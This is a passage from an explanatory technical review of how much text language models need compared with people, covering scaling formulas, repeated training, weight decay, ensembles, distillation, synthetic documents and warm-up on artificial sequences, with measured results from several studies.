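Knoche thinks size matters most in driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion while supervising its software. Both companies also train in simulated worlds, so Knoche doesn't think the lack of a simulator explains the difference. But the network that steers the car has to fit on the car's computer. Knoche puts the memory of Tesla's current computer at 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A network that small would need enormous amounts of data to compensate, and past a certain point more data would not help.

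The 8-billion-parameter example shows that the reasoning is logically sound, since a small network trained far past its optimum can use a hundred times more data than a large one. It is less clear that the reasoning applies to cars. *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the computer's total memory at about 32 gigabytes across two chips, enough for 64 billion parameters if nothing else needed the space. The planned successor, AI5, would have about 96 gigabytes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on 22 November 2026 that cars would stay on the current computer because it is "enough to solve superhuman driving", according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026). His statement is weak evidence against Knoche because it is a forecast and he has a financial interest in selling cars.

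Waymo's measurements are better evidence. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving. The networks predicted how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. For a given amount of compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Driving failures in simulation fell steadily as training compute rose.

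The best network size grew as the 0.63 power of compute. If that trend continued, Baniodeh and colleagues could increase their compute about 20,000-fold, even counting from the largest network they trained, before the best size exceeded 64 billion parameters. They concluded that gains from training could carry over directly to onboard systems because the networks are so small. On this evidence, the car's memory did not limit them.

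There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Waymo's networks received positions, speeds and road lines directly, and a network that works from raw camera images has more to do. "Best" also means best for a given amount of compute, so a larger network could still have needed fewer hours of driving. The loss curve flattened at the high end, possibly because the networks were approaching the limit of what anyone could predict from those inputs. Baniodeh and colleagues also list repeated data and a limited dataset as possible causes.

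Byrnes has a more basic objection to explaining the driving gap by size. A fair comparison would give a general-purpose learning program eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by thirty hours in a car. Byrnes says no existing program could learn to drive this way, or somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche expects such a program would also be too large for the car. Knoche thinks the enlarged game-playing program could probably learn to drive, but it would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Nobody has built it, so the disagreement is untested.

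### If size and data interact

Patel's argument relies on the Chinchilla formula's separate terms for size and data. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of these terms to a power k, but the derivation still holds. Two models have the same loss exactly when their sums are equal, whatever k is, so the limit is still (1 + β / α)^(1/β), though the fitted values of α and β change.

| Training runs | Formula | α | β | Limit |
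|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Farseer | With interaction | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Meta's own | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| Meta's own | With interaction | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

Allowing for the interaction lowers the limit for both collections. Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result holds up well, and his figure of ten may even overstate the data savings from model size alone.

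### Repetition and extrapolation

A more serious weakness is that the formula describes a single pass through the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the data term to both the finite training sample and the finite number of training steps. In a single pass, fewer tokens mean fewer steps, so the formula cannot separate the effect of having less text from the effect of training for fewer steps. An infinitely large network would have barely begun to train after one pass through 200 million tokens. People reread, rehearse and remember, and a developer with little text would also make many passes through it. Size also lowers loss more steeply in networks trained repeatedly on the same data with strong regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising), so the limit of seven or eight applies to single-pass training, not to large networks in general.

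The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the measurements. A network with 100 trillion parameters is about 6,000 times larger than the largest one in DeepMind's experiments, and 200 million tokens is a twenty-fifth of the smallest amount of text used in them. That is two millionths of a token per parameter. The formula already failed at 0.4 tokens per parameter, where Besiroglu and colleagues found losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, for reasons they couldn't identify. If that pattern continued, very large networks trained in the ordinary way would do even worse on scarce text than the formula predicts. Branwen's proposal depends on a different kind of training reversing that pattern.

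### Synapses and parameters

Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Some neuroscientific results suggest thousands, and researchers have needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Much of that detail may not help with learning. A large share of the brain also handles vision and movement, and networks for data other than language tend to need far fewer parameters than language models at the same compute.

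The number of parameters a synapse is worth matters little to Patel's argument, because the limit already allows for a model of infinite size. If a synapse is worth a thousand parameters, the saving relative to a compute-optimal model with 5 trillion parameters rises from a factor of 4.1 to 6.8. If it is worth a tenth of a parameter, the saving falls to a factor of 1.7. Byrnes thinks the whole comparison misses what matters. He grants that it is coherent to picture the brain as an enormous language model, but points out that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

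### Equal loss and equal skill

The formula compares networks at equal loss, which measures next-token prediction, and people are bad at that task. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small model by current standards, seems to predict the next token better than humans do, while people remain far better at many things that matter more. A person therefore has no obvious place on the loss curve. A model can match people at next-token prediction with far less text than a frontier model receives, so the gap on that measure would be much smaller than 100,000. The gap in reasoning or practical skill may be as large as Patel says, but the formula doesn't predict those abilities directly.

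A small fall in loss could also bring a large gain in some skill, including the ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt. At a panel held by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, one speaker argued, like Knoche, that comparisons with untrained networks are misleading. The speaker said that the difference in efficiency between an MIT undergraduate and a trained language model is much smaller on a new task. If larger models keep getting better at learning new tasks, size could reduce the extra data needed for a new skill by much more than a factor of seven. This possibility is consistent with the Chinchilla formula, which includes only the text used in training.

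## Learning more from a fixed text by repetition, regularisation and ensembles

A developer with plenty of chips and little text can train a model on the same text many times. More developers are approaching that position. Training compute grows about fourfold a year and web text only about 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The Chinchilla formula treats every training token as new, so it is little help here.

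### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs on the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. After that, each further pass adds less. Their formula keeps the Chinchilla data term but replaces the number of tokens with an effective number:

D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

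U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, three extra passes count as 2.7U new tokens and fifteen count as 9.5U. No number of extra passes can count as more than 15U.

According to this formula, repeating text can stop helping but never makes a model worse. Real models do get worse if they train too long on the same text. When Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula, they left out most of the runs where this happened.

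Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each with models of the same size that had read various amounts of text once. For example, if 1 billion tokens read four times give the same loss as 3.4 billion read once, the 3 billion repeated tokens are worth 2.4 billion new ones, or 0.8 of a new token each.

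A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Over eight epochs, the average value depended heavily on how long the model trained relative to its size. It was about 0.65 for models that processed 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and zero or less for models that processed only 5. (A negative value means the model ended up worse than after a single pass.) Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than most of the differences between recipes.

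### Overfitting and weight decay

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when the training text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as a person hears and reads by age eighteen.

The first experiments used the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model. With 300 million parameters, more epochs lowered the loss at first and then raised it as the model overfitted. Larger models also overfitted. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The best loss from this recipe was 3.75, and more compute could not improve it.

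The remedy was weight decay, an old form of regularisation that shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero. This makes it harder for the model to memorise one odd sentence, but it can still learn patterns that recur throughout the text. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a value many copied from GPT-3. The best values here were 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual setting.

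With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned for each size, larger models were always better. The losses fitted a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

Regularisation makes larger models useful again when text is scarce, but the gains from size alone soon run out. Doubling the model roughly halves the gap between its loss and 3.43, the loss an infinitely large model would reach, whereas in single-pass training it cuts the part of the loss that depends on size by only about a fifth. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within about 0.04 of 3.43. The standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match that model, and only 2.29 times as much to match the infinitely large one.

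### Why averaging separately trained models helps

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they read the text. As more models of 300 million parameters each were averaged, the loss approached 3.34, and three were enough to beat the 3.43 of an infinitely large single model. By the fitted curves, two such models have a loss of about 3.46, compared with about 3.51 for a single model with the same total number of parameters, 600 million.

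Averaging helps because part of each model's error is its own. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analysed this in a simplified kind of network, where the error of an ensemble of K models is

shared error + individual error / K

The shared error arises because every model learned from the same limited text. The individual error comes from chance differences between training runs, and it partly cancels when the models are combined. If the shared error is 0.5 and the individual error is 0.4, one model has an error of 0.9, an ensemble of two has 0.7 and an ensemble of four has 0.6. Adding more models can't bring the error below 0.5. Kim and colleagues' measurements roughly followed this pattern, with the excess loss falling in proportion to 1/K for an ensemble of K models.

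In the theory, the individual error keeps growing if training continues for too long, while the shared error stays bounded. The members of an ensemble can therefore train past the point where a lone model should stop. Kim and colleagues had already found in experiments that their ensembles did best when each member trained for about twice as many epochs as a model meant to work alone, with half the weight decay. Each member was worse on its own, but the limit for the ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27.

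Ensembles may also help because their members learn different clues to the same answer. For example, a passage may point to the word "Paris" by mentioning both France and the Seine. According to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Kim and colleagues cite, a single network tends to rely on one sufficient clue and neglect the others. Separately trained networks rely on different clues, so their average uses more of them. This theory is compatible with the error formula, but neither Kim and colleagues' results nor Yang and colleagues' show that real language models differ in this way. The benefit of ensembling is well supported, however. In Yang and colleagues' test on 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model twice as wide, for the same training compute.

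Increasing both the size and the number of models in the ensemble gave the lowest figure, an estimated 3.17 for infinitely many infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues calculate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That multiplier depends on several extrapolations, each building on the last. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75.

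### Distillation and a test on mathematical text

Running five or eight models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, but a developer can transfer most of the benefit to one model by distillation, which trains a "student" on the output of a "teacher". Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models of 300 million parameters as the teacher. They had it generate text without any prompt, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of 300 million parameters on the mixture. The teacher's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the compute per prediction, and its loss was also below the 3.43 limit for a single regularised model of any size.

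A single 300-million-parameter model could teach a fresh copy of the same design to outperform it, although the teacher's text contained no information that was not in the original. The student probably does better because it combines the teacher's solution with the different one it would have found from its own random start, and so works like a small ensemble. The method is also a simple way of using synthetic text.

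The largest multiplier in the paper comes from further training a model that had already been trained. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. They then measured its average score on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6% |
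| Smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, published settings | 39.2% |

The ensembles beat the model trained on all the text, with a reported 17.5-fold saving in data. However, much of the gain came from using smaller batches, which the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't use. With equally good settings, that model would probably have scored higher and the saving would have been smaller. The result is still useful evidence that the methods work on a task people care about, and on a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

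### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to get the lowest loss by training on 100 million tokens of web text. Three tracks limit training to 15 minutes, one hour and two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and a fourth has almost no limit. The starting model takes about 47 minutes and $12 to train, and has a loss of 3.402.

The early records were multipliers of 2.4 and then 5.5. An organiser said in the *NanoGPT Slowrun* thread on Hacker News that the project had borrowed heavy regularisation and ensembling from the paper by Kim and colleagues. By 19 March 2026, Q Labs had reached a multiplier of 10 with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models totalling 18 billion parameters.

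Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9 in June. Training many models from scratch is wasteful, because each one spends its first epochs learning the same basics. Their method, q0, collects many models from only a few training runs:

- As in Branwen's proposal, the learning rate repeatedly jumps up and then falls, here over two epochs, so the network moves from one solution to another. The program saves a copy at the end of every cycle.
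- After the first few cycles, each new copy learns from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text, so later copies tend to be better.
- A small set of text kept out of training determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average. The best combination often includes copies that are mediocre on their own but correct the others' mistakes.

Mandal and colleagues calculate multipliers from a reference curve made with nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. The curve gives the best loss nanochat reached at each token count from 100 million to 2 billion. In the table, the multipliers for the eight-model ensemble and the two complete q0 runs are theirs, and the other four come from comparing published losses with the same curve.

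| Training on 100 million tokens | Total epochs | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| One run, averaging four copies from the last epoch | 4 | 3.326 | 4.5 |
| Eight separate models, 32 epochs each | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 without learning from earlier copies | 256 | 3.028 | 10.8 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

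A single pass, with no repetition or averaging, has a multiplier of 2.3. Nanochat did very badly with only 100 million tokens, reaching a loss of 4.73, so part of the 12.9 multiplier comes from a better-designed and better-tuned model than the reference. Repetition and ensembling account for the rest, a factor of about 5.6.

The order in which a developer adopts these methods also matters, because averaging models is worthwhile only after each has learned most of what it can from the text. An ensemble of four models trained for one epoch each had a loss of 3.687, much worse than the 3.365 of one model trained for four epochs.

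Going from 256 epochs to 960 took almost four times as much training and raised the multiplier by only 8%. In the larger run, the networks processed 96 billion tokens to replace about 1.2 billion new ones. Mandal and colleagues also point out that q0 matches the eight-model ensemble after 56 epochs instead of 256, but each q0 epoch takes more compute. In q0, text passes five times through the middle ten of the network's thirty layers throughout training, while the older ensemble did this for only half of its training. Based on the number of layers the text passes through, a q0 epoch takes about 1.4 times as much compute, plus the compute needed to run the earlier copy as a teacher.

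Inference also takes a lot of compute. The best 256-epoch version of q0 averages the predictions of 128 networks for every token, though averaging 16 works nearly as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the networks into one model but did not try it.

They also report a 16-fold saving on three question-answering benchmarks, but this figure is less reliable than the one for loss. The average score across the benchmarks rose only from 65.7% to 66.0% between the two q0 runs, yet that raised the multiplier from 14.2 to 16.0. The standard error on each benchmark was at least one percentage point.

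The improvement from 2.4 to 12.9 is probably smaller than it looks, because the baseline seems to have changed. A commenter in the Hacker News thread questioned using modded-nanogpt, which its contributors had optimised for speed, as the baseline. Measured against the nanochat curve, the contest's $12 starting model has a multiplier of 3.9. If this is the model that originally had 2.4, the change of baseline alone raised its measured data efficiency by about 60%.

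The June result, a 12.9-fold saving in data, is the latest documented record, well short of the hundredfold saving that the organisers have forecast. The models involved are also very small. After 960 epochs on about half as many words as a person takes in by the age of eighteen, the ensemble matches a small network trained on 1.3 billion tokens. Frontier models are trained on tens of trillions.

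### Where repetition stops helping

On a fixed text, larger models overfit sooner. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 with 127 million parameters to about 4 with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed at about four across a fifty-fold range of sizes. Their formula for the penalty, compared with reading the same number of fresh tokens, is

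penalty = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N / U

R is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 5 billion unique tokens, z is 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.012 bits per byte. With 1 billion unique tokens instead, z is 3 and the penalty is about 0.066 bits per byte.

In Chai and Xiong's fit, a fixed text has a best model size as well as a best number of epochs. For 500 million tokens, these are 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more compute would raise the loss. But Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay. Kim and colleagues' models kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters on less than half as much text, so the size at which larger models stop helping depends on the training recipe.

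*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows how much a better training recipe can increase the number of useful epochs. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. With ordinary large batches, the loss stopped improving after 8 epochs, at 3.124. With batches an eighth as large, it improved for 20 epochs and reached 2.977. Smaller batches make each training step noisier, which probably makes it harder for the network to memorise particular sentences. When Min also cut the documents into different sequences in every epoch, used the same embedding table for input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to that table, the number of useful epochs rose to 32 and the loss fell to 2.946.

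With the smaller batches, a weight decay of only 0.3 was enough for this model. Heavy weight decay and small batches are therefore partly substitutes, so a developer who already uses one should expect a smaller gain from adding the other.

### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe they fitted a curve of the form L = E + A / D^α. The exponents α were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors E were between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes have exactly the same exponent and floor, the better one needs the same fraction of the other's data to reach the same L, however large D is. On that basis, Kim and colleagues predict that the fivefold saving will persist.

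The measurements support this over an eightfold range of data, but they are weak evidence about frontier models. On these curves, a fivefold data saving at 10 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.05. The fitted loss floors differ by up to 0.07, so a small error in one of them could double the saving or eliminate it.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens, and used Muennighoff and colleagues' formula with an R* that varies:

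R* = e^10.93 × (D / N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

The limit R* is roughly proportional to D^(−0.42), where D is the number of unique tokens, so it depends mainly on the amount of text, and repetition is worth less when there is more of it. Qin and colleagues describe the limit as shrinking both when models grow and when each parameter has more text, but the two powers of N almost cancel. For a model with 20 unique tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition of 200 million tokens is worth about 21 extra copies of the text. For 20 billion tokens it is worth about 3 copies, and for 10 trillion about a quarter of a copy. The last figure extrapolates more than 300-fold beyond the largest amount of text Qin and colleagues tested, and the uncertainty in both exponents is wide.

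This limit may be too low, because Qin and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences for every run, the size at which Min's models stopped improving early. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, Qin and colleagues' formula implies that less than one extra epoch captures 90% of the possible benefit, while Min's fit puts the best stopping point at about 214 epochs. That run would occupy 6,144 H100 chips for about 22.6 years, because small batches leave little work to divide among more chips. Min calls the estimate of 214 epochs illustrative. It also doesn't measure how much data is saved, since the later epochs might add very little.

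The papers also disagree about smaller models. Qin and colleagues find that a repeated token loses value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find that it gains value. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the method. Qin and colleagues infer the value from a fitted formula, in which a tiny error in loss can shift the estimate greatly. The formula also cannot represent a model that repetition has made worse, which happened in about a quarter of the runs Chai and Xiong could check. Chai and Xiong read the value from measured losses, which is more trustworthy, but they trained without weight decay, so it is unclear how far their result applies to well-regularised models.

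*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a shortage of text raises the loss of large models more than that of small ones, even with strong weight decay. The gap in loss between training on 100 million tokens and on 400 million widened steadily as models grew from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This matches the interaction between size and data that Videau and colleagues reported. It means that very large networks have the most to gain from any method that extracts more from a fixed text.

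Xu and colleagues tested one such method, which adds a second task to ordinary training. The model also predicts the next token from a copy of the passage with random tokens hidden, so it cannot rely on recognising the exact wording. With 100 million training tokens, the method lowered loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and by 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that for infinitely large models trained on 200 million to 400 million tokens, it helps as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

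Repetition almost certainly remains useful for a few epochs at any scale developers now use. It is unclear whether hundreds of epochs and large ensembles would reduce the data a frontier developer needs by a factor of five or hardly at all. The experiments stop at a few billion parameters and a few tens of billions of unique tokens, and the best recipes have been tested only at much smaller scales.

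### Why these multipliers do not multiply

The figures 5.17, 17.5 and 12.9 cannot be multiplied to give a combined saving of more than a thousandfold, because each has a different baseline and the methods overlap.

| Source | Multiplier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, web text | 5.17 | Repeated training with ordinary weight decay |
| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | 17.5 | Further training of an existing model with published settings |
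| Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 | Small nanochat models |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.3 | Repeated training with strong weight decay |

The first three all use repetition and ensembles, so multiplying them together would count the same improvement several times. Two multipliers can reasonably be combined when one method's result is the other's baseline and both were measured on similar text at a similar scale. On 200 million tokens, strong weight decay saves a factor of 2.29 over the standard recipe, and hiding tokens saves a further factor of 1.3 on top of that. A combined factor of about 3 is therefore a fair guess.

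The roughly sevenfold limit on how much data larger models can save in single-pass training cannot be added to this list either. Kim and colleagues' figure of 5.17 is already for infinitely large models, and they measured it against a baseline model whose size they had tuned.

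## Synthetic text, artificial warm-up data and other training objectives

Kim and colleagues' distilled model was trained partly on text generated by an ensemble, so developers can change a model's training data without collecting more human text. Other methods train the model on artificial patterns first or give it a different prediction task. With any of these methods, the model may improve because it learns more from the same text or because it picks up something another model had already learned. In the second case, the data that the other model learned from should be included when counting the data used.

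### Writing new documents from old ones

Ordinary training treats every document as unrelated to the others. A paper that describes a new kind of network and a program that implements it may both be in the training text, but the model gets no direct practice at connecting them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to use these connections in three steps:

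1. Train a model on the text as usual, and search the text for pairs of similar documents.
2. Train the model further on these pairs, so that it learns to write the second document when given the first.
3. Give it real documents as starting points, have it write billions of tokens of new ones, and train a model from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

They tested this with 3 billion parameters at two scales, measuring average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks.

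| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Total tokens processed | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Accuracy with repetition only | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Accuracy with synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy with far more real text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

Synthetic text gave 42% of the benefit of extra real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger. Yang, Zhang and colleagues increased the real text 20-fold in the smaller experiment but only about 10-fold in the larger, because they ran out of unique documents. The conference version of *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* adds a model with 6 billion parameters and raises the best figure to 60%.

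Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. On that assumption, recovering 42% of the benefit of 20 times more data is worth 20^0.42, or about 3.5 times as much text. Recovering 60% is worth about 6 times as much, not the 12 times that proportional scaling would give. The result of the larger experiment is worth about 3 times as much text.

Even these multipliers may be too high. All the runs used the same training settings, so the repetition baseline, which made 20 passes through its text, lacked the retuned weight decay that helped Kim and colleagues so much. Adding synthetic text also cut the number of passes through the real text from 20 to 12.5 in the smaller experiment, which by itself should reduce overfitting. The benefit was less impressive for perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). On held-out web text, synthetic documents recovered about half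 the possible improvement in the smaller experiment but only a sixth in the larger one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by supposing that related documents share a hidden concept, c. To predict a document d₂ from a related document d₁, the model has to infer the concept and then write something else about it:

P(d₂ | d₁) = sum over all c of P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

Ordinary training gives little practice at the second factor, inferring a concept from a whole document. When the model received a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines. The explanation is plausible, but the main evidence is that another language model could name a concept shared by the two documents in each pair.

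The method also introduces factual errors. An automated check found them in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents. One synthetic article describes Chelsea selling the footballer Cesc Fàbregas to Arsenal, which never happened. The method doesn't work with very small models because they can't write coherent documents, so there is no scaling law for it yet.

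Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the original text. The only outside help was a small Qwen3 model, trained on other data, which judged whether two documents were similar. Most synthetic training text relies much more on outside help, because a strong "teacher" model writes or rewrites the documents. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, such text from *BeyondWeb*, a framework for generating training data, can be seven times as effective as real data, but the student's improvement soon levels off near the teacher's ability. The teacher was itself trained on an enormous dataset, so the overall saving in data is less than sevenfold.

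Byrnes objects to using any such method in a comparison with people. In a reply to Knoche, he points out that someone replaying a memory is not paying attention to the senses, so rehearsal replaces new data instead of adding to it. He thinks repetition and simulated practice are important for developers with plenty of compute and little data, but "somewhat off-topic" for comparing people with current AI. The same objection applies to synthetic documents. It is a fair point about how people learn, but the saving in human text is still real. Even with that saving, the smaller experiment used 50 times as much real text as a person takes in by age eighteen.

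### Warm-up on brackets and cellular automata

Another approach, called pre-pretraining, is to train the network briefly on artificial sequences before training it on language. These sequences can be strings of interleaved brackets, such as ( [ ( ] ) ), in which every opening bracket eventually has a closing one. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trace the best-known claim to a 2025 paper by Hu and others, who found in a single run that a model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer training tokens when first trained on brackets.

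In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a richer source. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Their grid was 12 by 12, and each cell held one of ten values. The rule was a small neural network with random parameters that computed each cell's next value from the cell and its eight neighbours. They ran the rule for many steps, turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token, and joined the grids into one long sequence. They kept only sequences that a file-compression program could not shrink to half their size, because simpler ones are too predictable. Each sequence had its own rule, so the language model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

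After 164 million of these tokens, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's input and output layers, kept the other parameters, and trained it on ordinary text. Counting the warm-up tokens, it reached the final loss of a network without the warm-up 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner, and it ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity in the main comparisons. In the largest test, which used 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text, a 1.6-fold speed-up means matching the network without the warm-up after about 61 billion tokens. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of real text helped less than the automata. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, for example, rose from 36.6% to 37.9% when the model had 32 attempts.

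Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that use information from earlier tokens. Performance fell most when Lee and colleagues reset those layers after the warm-up. Some components find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, and the warmed-up networks had 22 times as many of these as randomly initialised networks did. Automata contain no facts about the world, so the warm-up teaches the network a general skill that it would otherwise have to learn from text.

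A network can also get much of this head start from better random starting values. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with 400 million parameters and about 9 billion tokens of text, and found that training on automata first improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. This improved the network trained without automata by 9.0%, and training on automata first no longer made a difference.

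Stern and colleagues separated two questions that earlier work had often conflated. The first is whether a warm-up helps when added to a fixed amount of language training. For models with 336 million parameters trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about what a child hears, both brackets and automata helped, even against the best initialisation. By 1 billion tokens the benefit had disappeared. The second question is whether the warm-up is a good use of compute, and in their experiments it never was. With only 100 million tokens of text, extra passes through the text beat every artificial source. For models with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, neither brackets nor automata lowered the loss or raised benchmark scores.

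The networks' ability to predict the artificial sequences also began to decline as soon as language training started. Mixing the same sequences into every batch prevented this decline but did not significantly improve the networks' predictions of language.

The effect of a warm-up can also depend on the random seed. Riazhskykh and colleagues tested bracket warm-ups on six European languages with two tokenizers, running each set-up three times with different seeds. For their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and type of bracket string. The warm-up helped in all three runs in 20 combinations, hurt in all three in 6, and helped or hurt depending on the seed in the other 22. English had consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, so testing only English would have made the warm-up look more reliable than it was.

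The best evidence on the other side comes from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. With 3 billion parameters, a model warmed up on brackets averaged 62.3 on benchmarks after 63 billion tokens, while one without the warm-up averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up used about 1% of the training compute and saved at least 21 billion tokens, or a quarter. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but it was positive at every checkpoint.

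Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent improvement in judging which sentences are grammatical, although earlier researchers had thought that brackets teach something like grammar. The models did get better at retrieving words from much earlier in a passage, and a warm-up on automata, which have no grammar, helped about as much as brackets. Warming up on a task that only required removing duplicate tokens lowered the average score by 7.2 points. A model can solve this task by keeping a list of the tokens it has seen, without locating any particular one.

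The two groups' results are hard to reconcile fully. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores and did not vary the initialisation, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss and used smaller models. The long runs behind the 21-billion-token saving were also each done only once, and 0.3 points is a small margin. A saving of up to a quarter is possible at a few billion parameters, but the experiment needs repeating with a better initialisation before anyone relies on the result.

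### Filling in masked text

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens, whereas an ordinary (autoregressive) model learns to predict the next token. For each training passage, the program picks a fraction between 0 and 1, hides roughly that fraction of the tokens, and has the model predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over multiple steps.

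An ordinary model is trained on the same predictions each time it sees a passage, while a diffusion model is trained on different ones because a different set of tokens is hidden each time. This suggests that diffusion models should benefit from more epochs, and two groups found in 2025 that they did. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that ordinary models were ahead at around the compute-optimal point, but that diffusion models kept improving with more passes and showed no sign of overfitting. The paper also gives a formula for the amount of compute at which diffusion models take the lead.

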